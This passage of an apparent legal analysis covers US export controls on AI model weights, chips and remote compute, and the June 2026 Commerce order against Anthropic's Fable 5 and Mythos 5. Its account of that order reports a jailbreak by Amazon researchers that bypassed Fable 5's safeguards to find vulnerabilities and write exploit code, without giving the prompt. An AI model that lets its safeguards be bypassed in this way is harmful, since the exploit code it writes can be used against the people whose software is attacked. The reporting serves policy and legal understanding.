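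A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a US lab could therefore have received the weights without a licence. The same person in the same job at a Swiss or Israeli company's California subsidiary would have needed one, because neither country was on the list. The exclusion also required no screening, because the 2025 rule adopted only the definition of an employee from § 734.20 and left out that section's safeguards.

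That definition, in § 734.20(d)(2), requires either employment for at least a year or a long-term, full-time and exclusive contract. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the exclusion more loosely, as one for "persons employed by" the eligible organisations. The regulation is narrower, which matters for people on short or unusual contracts.

A contractor who had worked only for one lab for several years, under its direction, could qualify. A security consultant with several clients could not qualify as the lab's contract worker, because the work was not exclusive. A summer intern or someone on a six-month research fellowship would not qualify, because the position lasts less than a year and is not a long-term contract. It is less certain whether a new recruit on an open-ended contract qualifies. The word "permanent" suggests that they do from their first day, but a cautious employer might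 wait a year.

The text does not clearly say whether the exclusion covers visiting researchers and the staff of other companies. It refers to employees of organisations based in the listed countries, but does not state that the organisation must own the weights. Read literally, it would cover a foreign engineer with a permanent job at a US cloud company who handles another company's weights, or a professor with a permanent post at a British university who is visiting a US lab. It would not cover a visiting professor from a Chinese or Swiss university, or an engineer employed by an Indian outsourcing company. BIS might have rejected this reading, since § 734.20 defines employees by their relationship to the firm that holds the technology. BIS never had to decide, because it never enforced the rule.

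The exclusion was also limited to the licence requirement in its own paragraph, which BIS had imposed for regional stability reasons. BIS separately controlled 4E091 on anti-terrorism grounds for Iran, Syria and North Korea. Under this wording, a permanent employee who was an Iranian citizen might still have needed a licence.

### From non-enforcement to removal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced after protests from industry and US partners and allies that it would not enforce the rule.

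4E091 and the employee exclusion stayed in the EAR because a press release does not amend a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A lab could ignore 4E091 and rely on an enforcement policy that the government could change, or comply and accept costs that its competitors might avoid.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Under the government's regulatory agenda, the rule was to rescind portions of the 2025 framework and offer a more streamlined one.

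The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and mainly concerns overseas data centres and chips. BIS states there that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts of the rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing, but removed 4E091.

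### What applies to weights, code and methods now

Closed weights no longer have an ECCN of their own, but they are still subject to the EAR if they are in the United States or of US origin. If they count as technology and no other entry describes them, they are EAR99, and the control list does not require a licence to release them to a foreign colleague. This is an inference from how the EAR work, and a company that wants more certainty can ask BIS to classify its model.

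Other entries may still matter for specialised models. ECCN 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools. A general-purpose model looks more like a tool for writing such software than information about how to write it. The distinction is less clear for a model trained specifically for that task.

The end-user and end-use controls also remain, so a company could need a licence to give weights to someone who works for an organisation on the Entity List. BIS can still send a company an is-informed letter. The government restricted access without an enforced entry even before the repeal, when it barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026.

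Training code is easier to classify than weights because it is usually source code, which the deemed export rule covers. But a release needs a licence under the list only if an entry controls the code. The software entries closest to AI, 4D001 and 4D090, deal with developing or producing computers. They do not cover ordinary model-training code, so it is probably EAR99 as well.

Unpublished training methods fit the definition of technology best, because they are know-how that one researcher can explain to another, the kind of knowledge the deemed export rule was designed to control. However, 4E091 listed only the parameters of a finished model. ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing and producing advanced AI computers, but its January 2025 text expressly excluded technology for the "use" of those listed under 4A090. A researcher could therefore have described an unpublished training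 method to a foreign colleague without a licence under either entry, even if BIS had enforced the 2025 rule, and the removal of 4E091 did not change this.

A lab that designs its own chips faces separate control entries for technology for developing advanced chips. These entries still require licences for China and several other countries, and the exclusion for model weights never applied to employees who work on that technology.

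BIS knew that training methods were valuable. In the 2025 notice, it attributed part of closed models' lead over open ones to "proprietary algorithmic advances", which let developers get more capability from the same computation. Its data-centre standards gave proprietary training techniques the same high security rating as weights. But those standards governed how a data centre protected information, and did not require a researcher to get a licence before sharing a method with a colleague.

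## Does working on a controlled cluster count as an export?

An engineer at a US AI company who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa might run training jobs on a controlled cluster (a large group of networked AI chips that are subject to export controls), help maintain it, or read design documents for its chips. Running jobs has not counted as a release, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code, and the cluster is hardware. Maintenance and design work can involve a release, since both may require controlled information.

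Even then, the company often needs no licence. BIS has excluded deemed exports from its main controls on AI chips. Its November 2026 rule on remote computing depends on where a customer company is headquartered, regardless of its staff's nationality.

### Running jobs

Exporting a machine means sending it abroad. When an engineer submits a job to a cluster, the engineer gets back results and the machine stays where it is. The engineer may learn how fast the chips are, but not how to make them.

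The data can be a separate problem. If a job simulates a controlled product, the input files or results may contain controlled technology, and showing them to the engineer, on screen or on paper, may be a deemed export.

BIS addressed remote computing in three advisory opinions, its written answers to questions about particular situations. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises them. In 2009, BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses it to produce data and sends the data abroad. In 2014, it concluded that letting customers use a program in the cloud is not an export of the program, as long as they do not download it.

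The law firm Wiley describes the 2009 opinion more broadly in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), saying BIS decided that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. Until November 2026, a data centre could therefore rent chips to a company in China that would have needed a licence to buy them.

The opinions matter most for customers abroad, since a hosted program is usually object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover.

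Latham & Watkins points out that the opinions depend on their specific facts and deal with the duties of cloud providers, not users. A customer who designs a controlled product on a rented cluster and downloads the design in another country may still be exporting it. BIS's reasoning also did not cover the worry behind the 1980s dispute over university supercomputers, which was that a visitor could do military work on a machine without learning how to build one.

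### Maintaining and repairing the machines

A technician who replaces failed parts needs instructions, and those instructions may count as "technology" under the EAR. Whether sharing them requires a licence depends first on what the relevant ECCN covers. Many entries cover "use" technology, and information meets the EAR's definition of that term only if it covers all six activities listed there. An administrator who learns to operate, maintain and repair a server has received information on only three of them, but a full set of the manufacturer's service documents might cover all six.

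Even a full set of "use" technology for AI computers listed under ECCN 4A090 may be uncontrolled, because the January 2025 text of ECCN 4E001 excluded it. But BIS lists some servers with AI chips under other entries because of features such as encryption, and the technology entries for those servers may cover "use". The cluster's networking and storage equipment also needs its own classification.

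Repair work can also reveal how to develop or produce a chip. If a batch of chips keeps failing, for example, the manufacturer may send the cluster's engineers circuit diagrams and production test data to help them find the fault. These files may contain development or production technology even though the engineers want them for a repair. If the company keeps the files separate from the ordinary service manuals, it can let more people work on the machines without having to consider a licence.

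Administrators can often access other people's files. In its 2011 opinion, BIS considered foreign IT staff at a cloud provider who could access customers' controlled data. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that the provider did not need deemed export licences for these staff, because it was not the exporter of its customers' technology.

An AI company that owns its cluster has a weaker claim to this protection. If the controlled files are its own, it does more than provide computing power, and it may be releasing a file to an administrator who opens it. The company can still rely on BIS's 2016 explanation that unused access is not a release.

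### Design information about chips

A US company needs a licence to send technology for developing and producing advanced AI chips (ECCN 3E001) to China, but it may not need one to show the same technology to a Chinese employee in California.

The reason is an exclusion in § 742.6 of the EAR, which contains BIS's regional stability controls. In the June 2026 text of the eCFR's *Regional stability*, paragraph (a)(6) required licences for AI chips, some chipmaking equipment and the related software and technology. Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports from all these requirements. This exclusion was broader than the one for model weights. It applied to contractors and interns as well as permanent employees, wherever the employer was headquartered.

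The November 2026 rule changed the countries for which paragraph (a)(6) requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule mentions no change to the exclusion, which suggests that it still applies, but a company should check the amended paragraph before relying on it.

Paragraph (a)(10) of the same section sets stricter rules for some newer technologies, including gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced processes. For most of these technologies, the exclusion does not cover people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:5 or D:1, a list of countries of national security concern. China is in both groups.

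| Technology released in the United States | Regional stability licence for an Indian citizen? | Regional stability licence for a Chinese citizen? |
|---|---|---|
| Design or production of AI chips | No | No |
| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use | No | No |
| Chipmaking equipment listed in paragraph (a)(6) | No | No |
| Gate-all-around transistors | No | Yes, unless a general licence applies |
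| Listed quantum technology, and masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | No | Yes, unless the exemption for existing staff applies |

The exemption for existing staff covers employees and contractors who already worked for the organisation on 6 September 2024, and it extends to later versions of the same technology. It does not cover Chinese citizens who work with gate-all-around technology. BIS refers their employers to a separate general licence, a standing permission set out in a general order.

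A Chinese engineer at an AI company that designs its own chips could therefore be allowed to see the layout of its AI chip but not the details of the transistors. The difference is hard to justify by military importance alone, because BIS considers AI chips important enough to restrict their sale to Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

The exclusions remove only the licence requirements in these paragraphs. BIS may control the same technology for another reason, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and the end-user controls still apply.

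The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on its treatment of deemed exports in October 2023, when it revised the chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The exclusion for AI chip technology was still in the regulations more than two and a half years later.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered controlling the use of a machine directly through the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. As of 20 March, according to Latham & Watkins, that bill and a companion bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators were pending in the Senate Banking Committee.

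The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US export jurisdiction "from a location other than where the item is physically located", through the internet, a cloud service or another network connection. The access can be deliberate, knowing, reckless or negligent. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

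That definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad. A Chinese citizen in San Francisco who logs in to a cluster in Texas is a foreign person using a network connection from another location. If the Secretary made the necessary determination, BIS could require a licence for that login. Oddly, an engineer of the same nationality working at a terminal inside the Texas data centre would seem to fall outside the definition.

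The bill's supporters are concerned with a different problem, which is mainly access by foreign customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, spoke of the Chinese Communist Party's access to American chips in data centres outside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as covering some forms of foreign remote access to computing hosted in the United States. BIS could limit its regulations to foreign customers.

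The bill would authorise BIS to set controls, but BIS would still have to decide which items, users and uses need a licence. The Senate version mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance, which gives some indication of what Congress wants. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, expects that cloud companies will need to check foreign users more closely, especially those with possible ties to China.

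### From nationality to headquarters

BIS has restricted remote computing by controlling the chips. Since November 2023, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a business whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the business operates elsewhere. Some companies were unsure whether this requirement still applied after the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

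In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, and added conditions on remote users. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an applicant to list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must explain how the buyer will limit cloud services, including training and running AI models. A Chinese citizen who lives in Canada and works for a Canadian company would not have to be listed.

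These conditions applied only to buyers that needed a licence for the chips. A Chinese company could avoid them by renting chips from a data centre in a country where the operator needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote § 744.24 of the EAR to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for artificial intelligence.

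Section 744.24 took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology if three conditions hold:

- the supplier knows that the items are for use in a data centre;
- the data centre will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5;
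- the computing power provided will exceed 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power.

The EAR's broad definition of "knowledge" applies to the supplier. BIS reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

This approach differs from the Remote Access Security Act's. BIS requires a licence for supplying the hardware, based on what the hardware will do, so it does not need new authority over remote access itself. It has not declared that logging in to a computer is an export. Wiley's lawyers likewise conclude that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without fully reversing it.

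The licence requirement can also arise after the chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must apply, even if they had no part in the original sale.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions". Wiley says US export controls did not previously bar this kind of access, and Morrison Foerster describes several of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements as contestable.

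The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

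BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second in ordinary dense calculations, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A customer passes the threshold with 758 H200s, or 95 of the common eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough.

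The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or 758 chips, is small for a training cluster. At 8 bits, it corresponds to 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. A customer at the threshold would need just over two years at peak speed to perform the 10^26 operations at which BIS's former control on model weights began. Real training runs are well below peak speed and would take longer. The threshold therefore covers many customers that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, though 758 chips are plenty for running an existing model or training a smaller one. BIS says it wants to cover both training and running advanced models.

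TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. On its face, the test would cover a customer that rents 1,000 H200s for a week but not one that rents 700 for a year, although the second could do far more computing.

Operators also have to work out which machines to count together. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s at each of several unlinked sites without exceeding the threshold. Splitting up the chips would make it hard to train one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly during training, but it would matter much less for running many copies of a finished model.

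It is less clear how to count computing power when one site serves several Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. But Morrison Foerster refers to customers in the plural and advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves them. A cautious operator would add together the computing power for all these customers until BIS clarifies the rule. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be key subjects of public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

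### The same machines, different customers

Suppose a Japanese company runs a data centre in Osaka and rents out H200s. In each case below, only the customer has a possible connection to China.

| Customer | Person running the jobs | Chips rented | Does § 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company with no foreign parent | Chinese citizen in California | 1,000 | No |
| California subsidiary of a company based in Beijing | US citizen in California | 1,000 | Yes |
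| The same subsidiary | US citizen in California | 500 | No, because the total is about 7.9 million TPP |
| The same subsidiary, running only an online shop's recommender system | US citizen in California | 1,000 | No |
| Singapore company with no Chinese parent | Chinese citizen in Singapore | 1,000 | No |

The Chinese citizen at the US company is a foreign person under the deemed export rule, but needs no deemed export licence to run jobs, because doing so reveals no controlled technology. Their nationality is also irrelevant under § 744.24, because the computing power goes to a US company. The US citizen at the Beijing company's subsidiary could read any controlled file without a deemed export licence, but the data centre needs a licence before it provides the subsidiary with 1,000 chips.

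The operator would need a licence if it knew that the US company was renting the chips on behalf of the Beijing company. The US company's status would not change this, because BIS counts indirect access and computing "to or for" a company. The rule would be harder to apply if an employee secretly ran jobs for a Chinese company. The operator might have no reason to suspect anything, and the employee's nationality alone would not give it the knowledge that the rule requires.

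The result may change if the data centre is in Texas. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule in one place as applying to "overseas data centers" and in another to data centres "wherever located". But the licence requirement depends on an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which under the EAR means a change within a foreign country. Delivering chips from a US warehouse to a Texas data centre is none of these. The Beijing company's subsidiary could therefore probably rent all 1,000 chips in Texas without triggering § 744.24, unless BIS reads its rule more broadly. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that arrangement, because its definition includes a foreign person's use of machines inside the United States.

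## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic do, and was it lawful?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. It restricted access by nationality, whereas BIS's rule on remote computing, five months later, was based on where a customer has its headquarters.

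No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The department had a weak case for applying it to customers, who only send prompts and read the answers. Its case was stronger for employees who could copy the weights, but even for them, the regulation it cited was a poor match for a worldwide ban.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the newspaper Dawn.

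Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports and deemed reexports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened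 prompt criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

The letter had no exemption for staff, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not cover green-card holders.

Applying for licences was not a practical way to keep the service running, because BIS accepts only one foreign person per deemed export application and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic disabled both models that evening and left its others available. The shutdown also cut off foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

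Customers also had to consider their own compliance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company's internal tools might automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model.

### What the government and Anthropic said

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not mention the jailbreak in the letter. Other officials discussed it, mostly after the shutdown. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that the company refused and that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents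 his account alongside Anthropic's. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The worry behind the order was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a general method of bypassing them would have given those abilities to anyone with an account. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government may act before it has proof because it cannot take a capability back once that capability has spread.

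Anthropic disputed that the Amazon researchers had found any such thing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent and fair procedure set out in statute, and it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

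Anthropic's later tests supported its position on the specific findings. It reported that less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The tests show that the Amazon report revealed no unusual ability, but they cannot show what a more determined attacker might have gained from the same technique. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had urged the government to lift the restrictions before Anthropic reported these results.

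The jailbreak does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had the model with fewer safeguards, but concern about links to China might. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this. The public evidence is thin, but if either report is right, the military-intelligence rationale makes more sense for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5.

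### How the order ended

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions in a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all in the United States, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

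The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Read literally, the two letters now let a Canadian employee of Anthropic use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which has more.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the department needed to act within hours.

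Lutnick withdrew all the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the letter, in which Lutnick based the decision on a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion and on three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
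- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane's lawyers note, he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments, promising to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for joint research.

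Much of this resembled a scheme, meant to be voluntary, that President Trump had created by executive order on 2 June, ten days before the first letter. The order invited AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, but this did not legally prevent Lutnick's letter, because the order only declined to create new licensing and left BIS's existing powers in place. Anthropic's experience nevertheless gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, at the government's request.

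### What an is-informed letter can do

An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The power comes from several sections of part 744 of the EAR, which covers dangerous end uses and end users. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, often before publishing a broader rule. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters about its sales to China in 2025.

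The speed of an is-informed letter is useful when a shipment is about to leave, but the letter goes through fewer checks. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement before it sends an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

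A letter can add a licence requirement only to activity that the law already treats as an export. The activity restricted by the Anthropic letter therefore had to be an export, a reexport or a transfer. The letter also needed a legal provision that allowed BIS to restrict these models, and Lutnick cited two provisions.

The first was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA. It authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The provision suits an AI model in some respects, because a frontier model is plausibly an emerging technology and the statute lists informing a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control.

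The statute, however, applies to technologies that the government has identified through a set process. In an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a bipartisan group of four House members asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip that step. Kessler answered in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That may be right for part 744, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires.

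### Why a worldwide ban fits § 744.22 badly

Lutnick's second authority was § 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific transactions because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user". The section applies to the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

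The letter covered every foreign person, as the EAR defines the term, including citizens of Canada and the United Kingdom. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

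The department could have answered that section 744.22(b) deals with diversion, and that an item sent to a friendly country can still end up in China. Chinese intelligence officers could open accounts through a company in Singapore or use a Canadian's password. A control limited to users in China would be easy to avoid when anyone can reach the product over the internet.

That argument supports a broad geographical control more than one based on nationality. Under the letter, an American working for Chinese military intelligence could have kept using Fable 5, but a British cancer researcher in Boston could not. BIS is usually more careful. In its Entity List guidance, it considers whether a person still works for a listed organisation, whereas the Anthropic letter required no link to any military or government.

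The nationality test was also unusual for a control on new technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the White House under President Biden, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration generally left deemed exports out of such controls to avoid disrupting business in the United States. Its 2025 control on model weights exempted most employees.

### Does answering a prompt release the model?

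The letter applied to the models themselves. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions the letter covered, including sending or taking a model out of the United States, moving it within or between foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. None of these obviously includes a customer typing a question and reading the answer.

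Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On his reading, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers and only had to withhold the weights. Relying on that reading would have been rash, because Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide and faced criminal penalties if it was wrong. Commerce evidently meant to cover access, because Lutnick's second letter permitted certain partners "to access" Mythos 5.

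For a customer in another country, the question is whether anything controlled has left the United States. The weights stay on the company's servers, and only the model's answers reach the customer. BIS's advisory opinions had treated cloud computing similarly. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, but under Lutnick's theory BIS already had that power.

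For a foreign person inside the United States, the test under § 734.15 is whether an answer "reveals" the model's technology or source code, or passes it on. Fable 5 customers never see the model's weights, architecture or code. They may learn a good deal about what it can do, but not how to build it.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay also relies on BIS's 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. This argument is less convincing here because Anthropic's customers were actually using the model. The stronger argument is that using the model did not reveal the technology inside it.

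### The comparison with object code

The essay's comparison with object code is more useful. Giving a foreign employee in California a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. A Fable 5 customer gets less than that employee, because the customer never has the model file.

The comparison to object code is limited because BIS chose to exempt object code and could decide differently about AI models in a new rule. It also doesn't help a customer in Toronto, because the exemption applies only inside the United States. That customer's case depends on the fact that Anthropic has not sent the model anywhere.

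### The argument from distillation

Commerce had a better argument available based on distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of extracting abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can transfer most of what makes a model valuable, it seems artificial to say that a customer receives only text.

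Distillation is a serious reason to restrict some customers, but it does not show that every answer is a release. It produces a new model with different weights, which imitates the original and may be worse. It also takes many questions, as well as chips and skilled staff for the training. Someone who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet receives none of the model's technology in any ordinary sense, even if a million such answers would help a competitor.

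The government might reply that a large collection of answers is technology, because it is information necessary for developing the new model. That could justify requiring a licence for a particular customer's bulk use. BIS's 2025 control on weights was more modest. Under it, training on another model's outputs could add to the new model's operation count, but did not make those outputs an export of the old model.

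### Could the answers themselves be technology?

Three days after the shutdown, before the letter was public, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another argument the government could make. A model's answer might itself contain technology as the EAR defines it, for example if it explains how to build a controlled hacking tool. Showing that answer to a foreign person would then be a written release of technology, even if the person learns nothing about the model.

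This view works well for individual answers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* takes a similar view, that a model's outputs can be controlled technology, depending on the transaction. A lab that asks its model for weapons information in a safety test may therefore release controlled technology to whoever runs the test, even if the model is uncontrolled.

It is much harder to justify a ban on the whole model. Most answers contain no listed technology, and Lutnick did not name any controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 might help someone develop. The worrying answers do not exist yet when a customer opens an account, so BIS's remark about potential access applies better to those answers than to the model. Rozenshtein recognised this difficulty and thought the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted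 to block the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend largely on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

The different kinds of access lead to different results under the release rule:

| What the foreign person does | What they receive | Is it an export or a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts Fable 5 from Toronto | Answers | Probably not, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers |
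| Prompts Fable 5 from California | Answers | Probably not, because the answers do not reveal the weights or code |
| Gets an answer that contains listed technology | That technology | Yes, for that answer, and the licence depends on its ECCN and the person's country |
| Copies the weights as an engineer at Anthropic | The trained model | Probably, if weights are technology |
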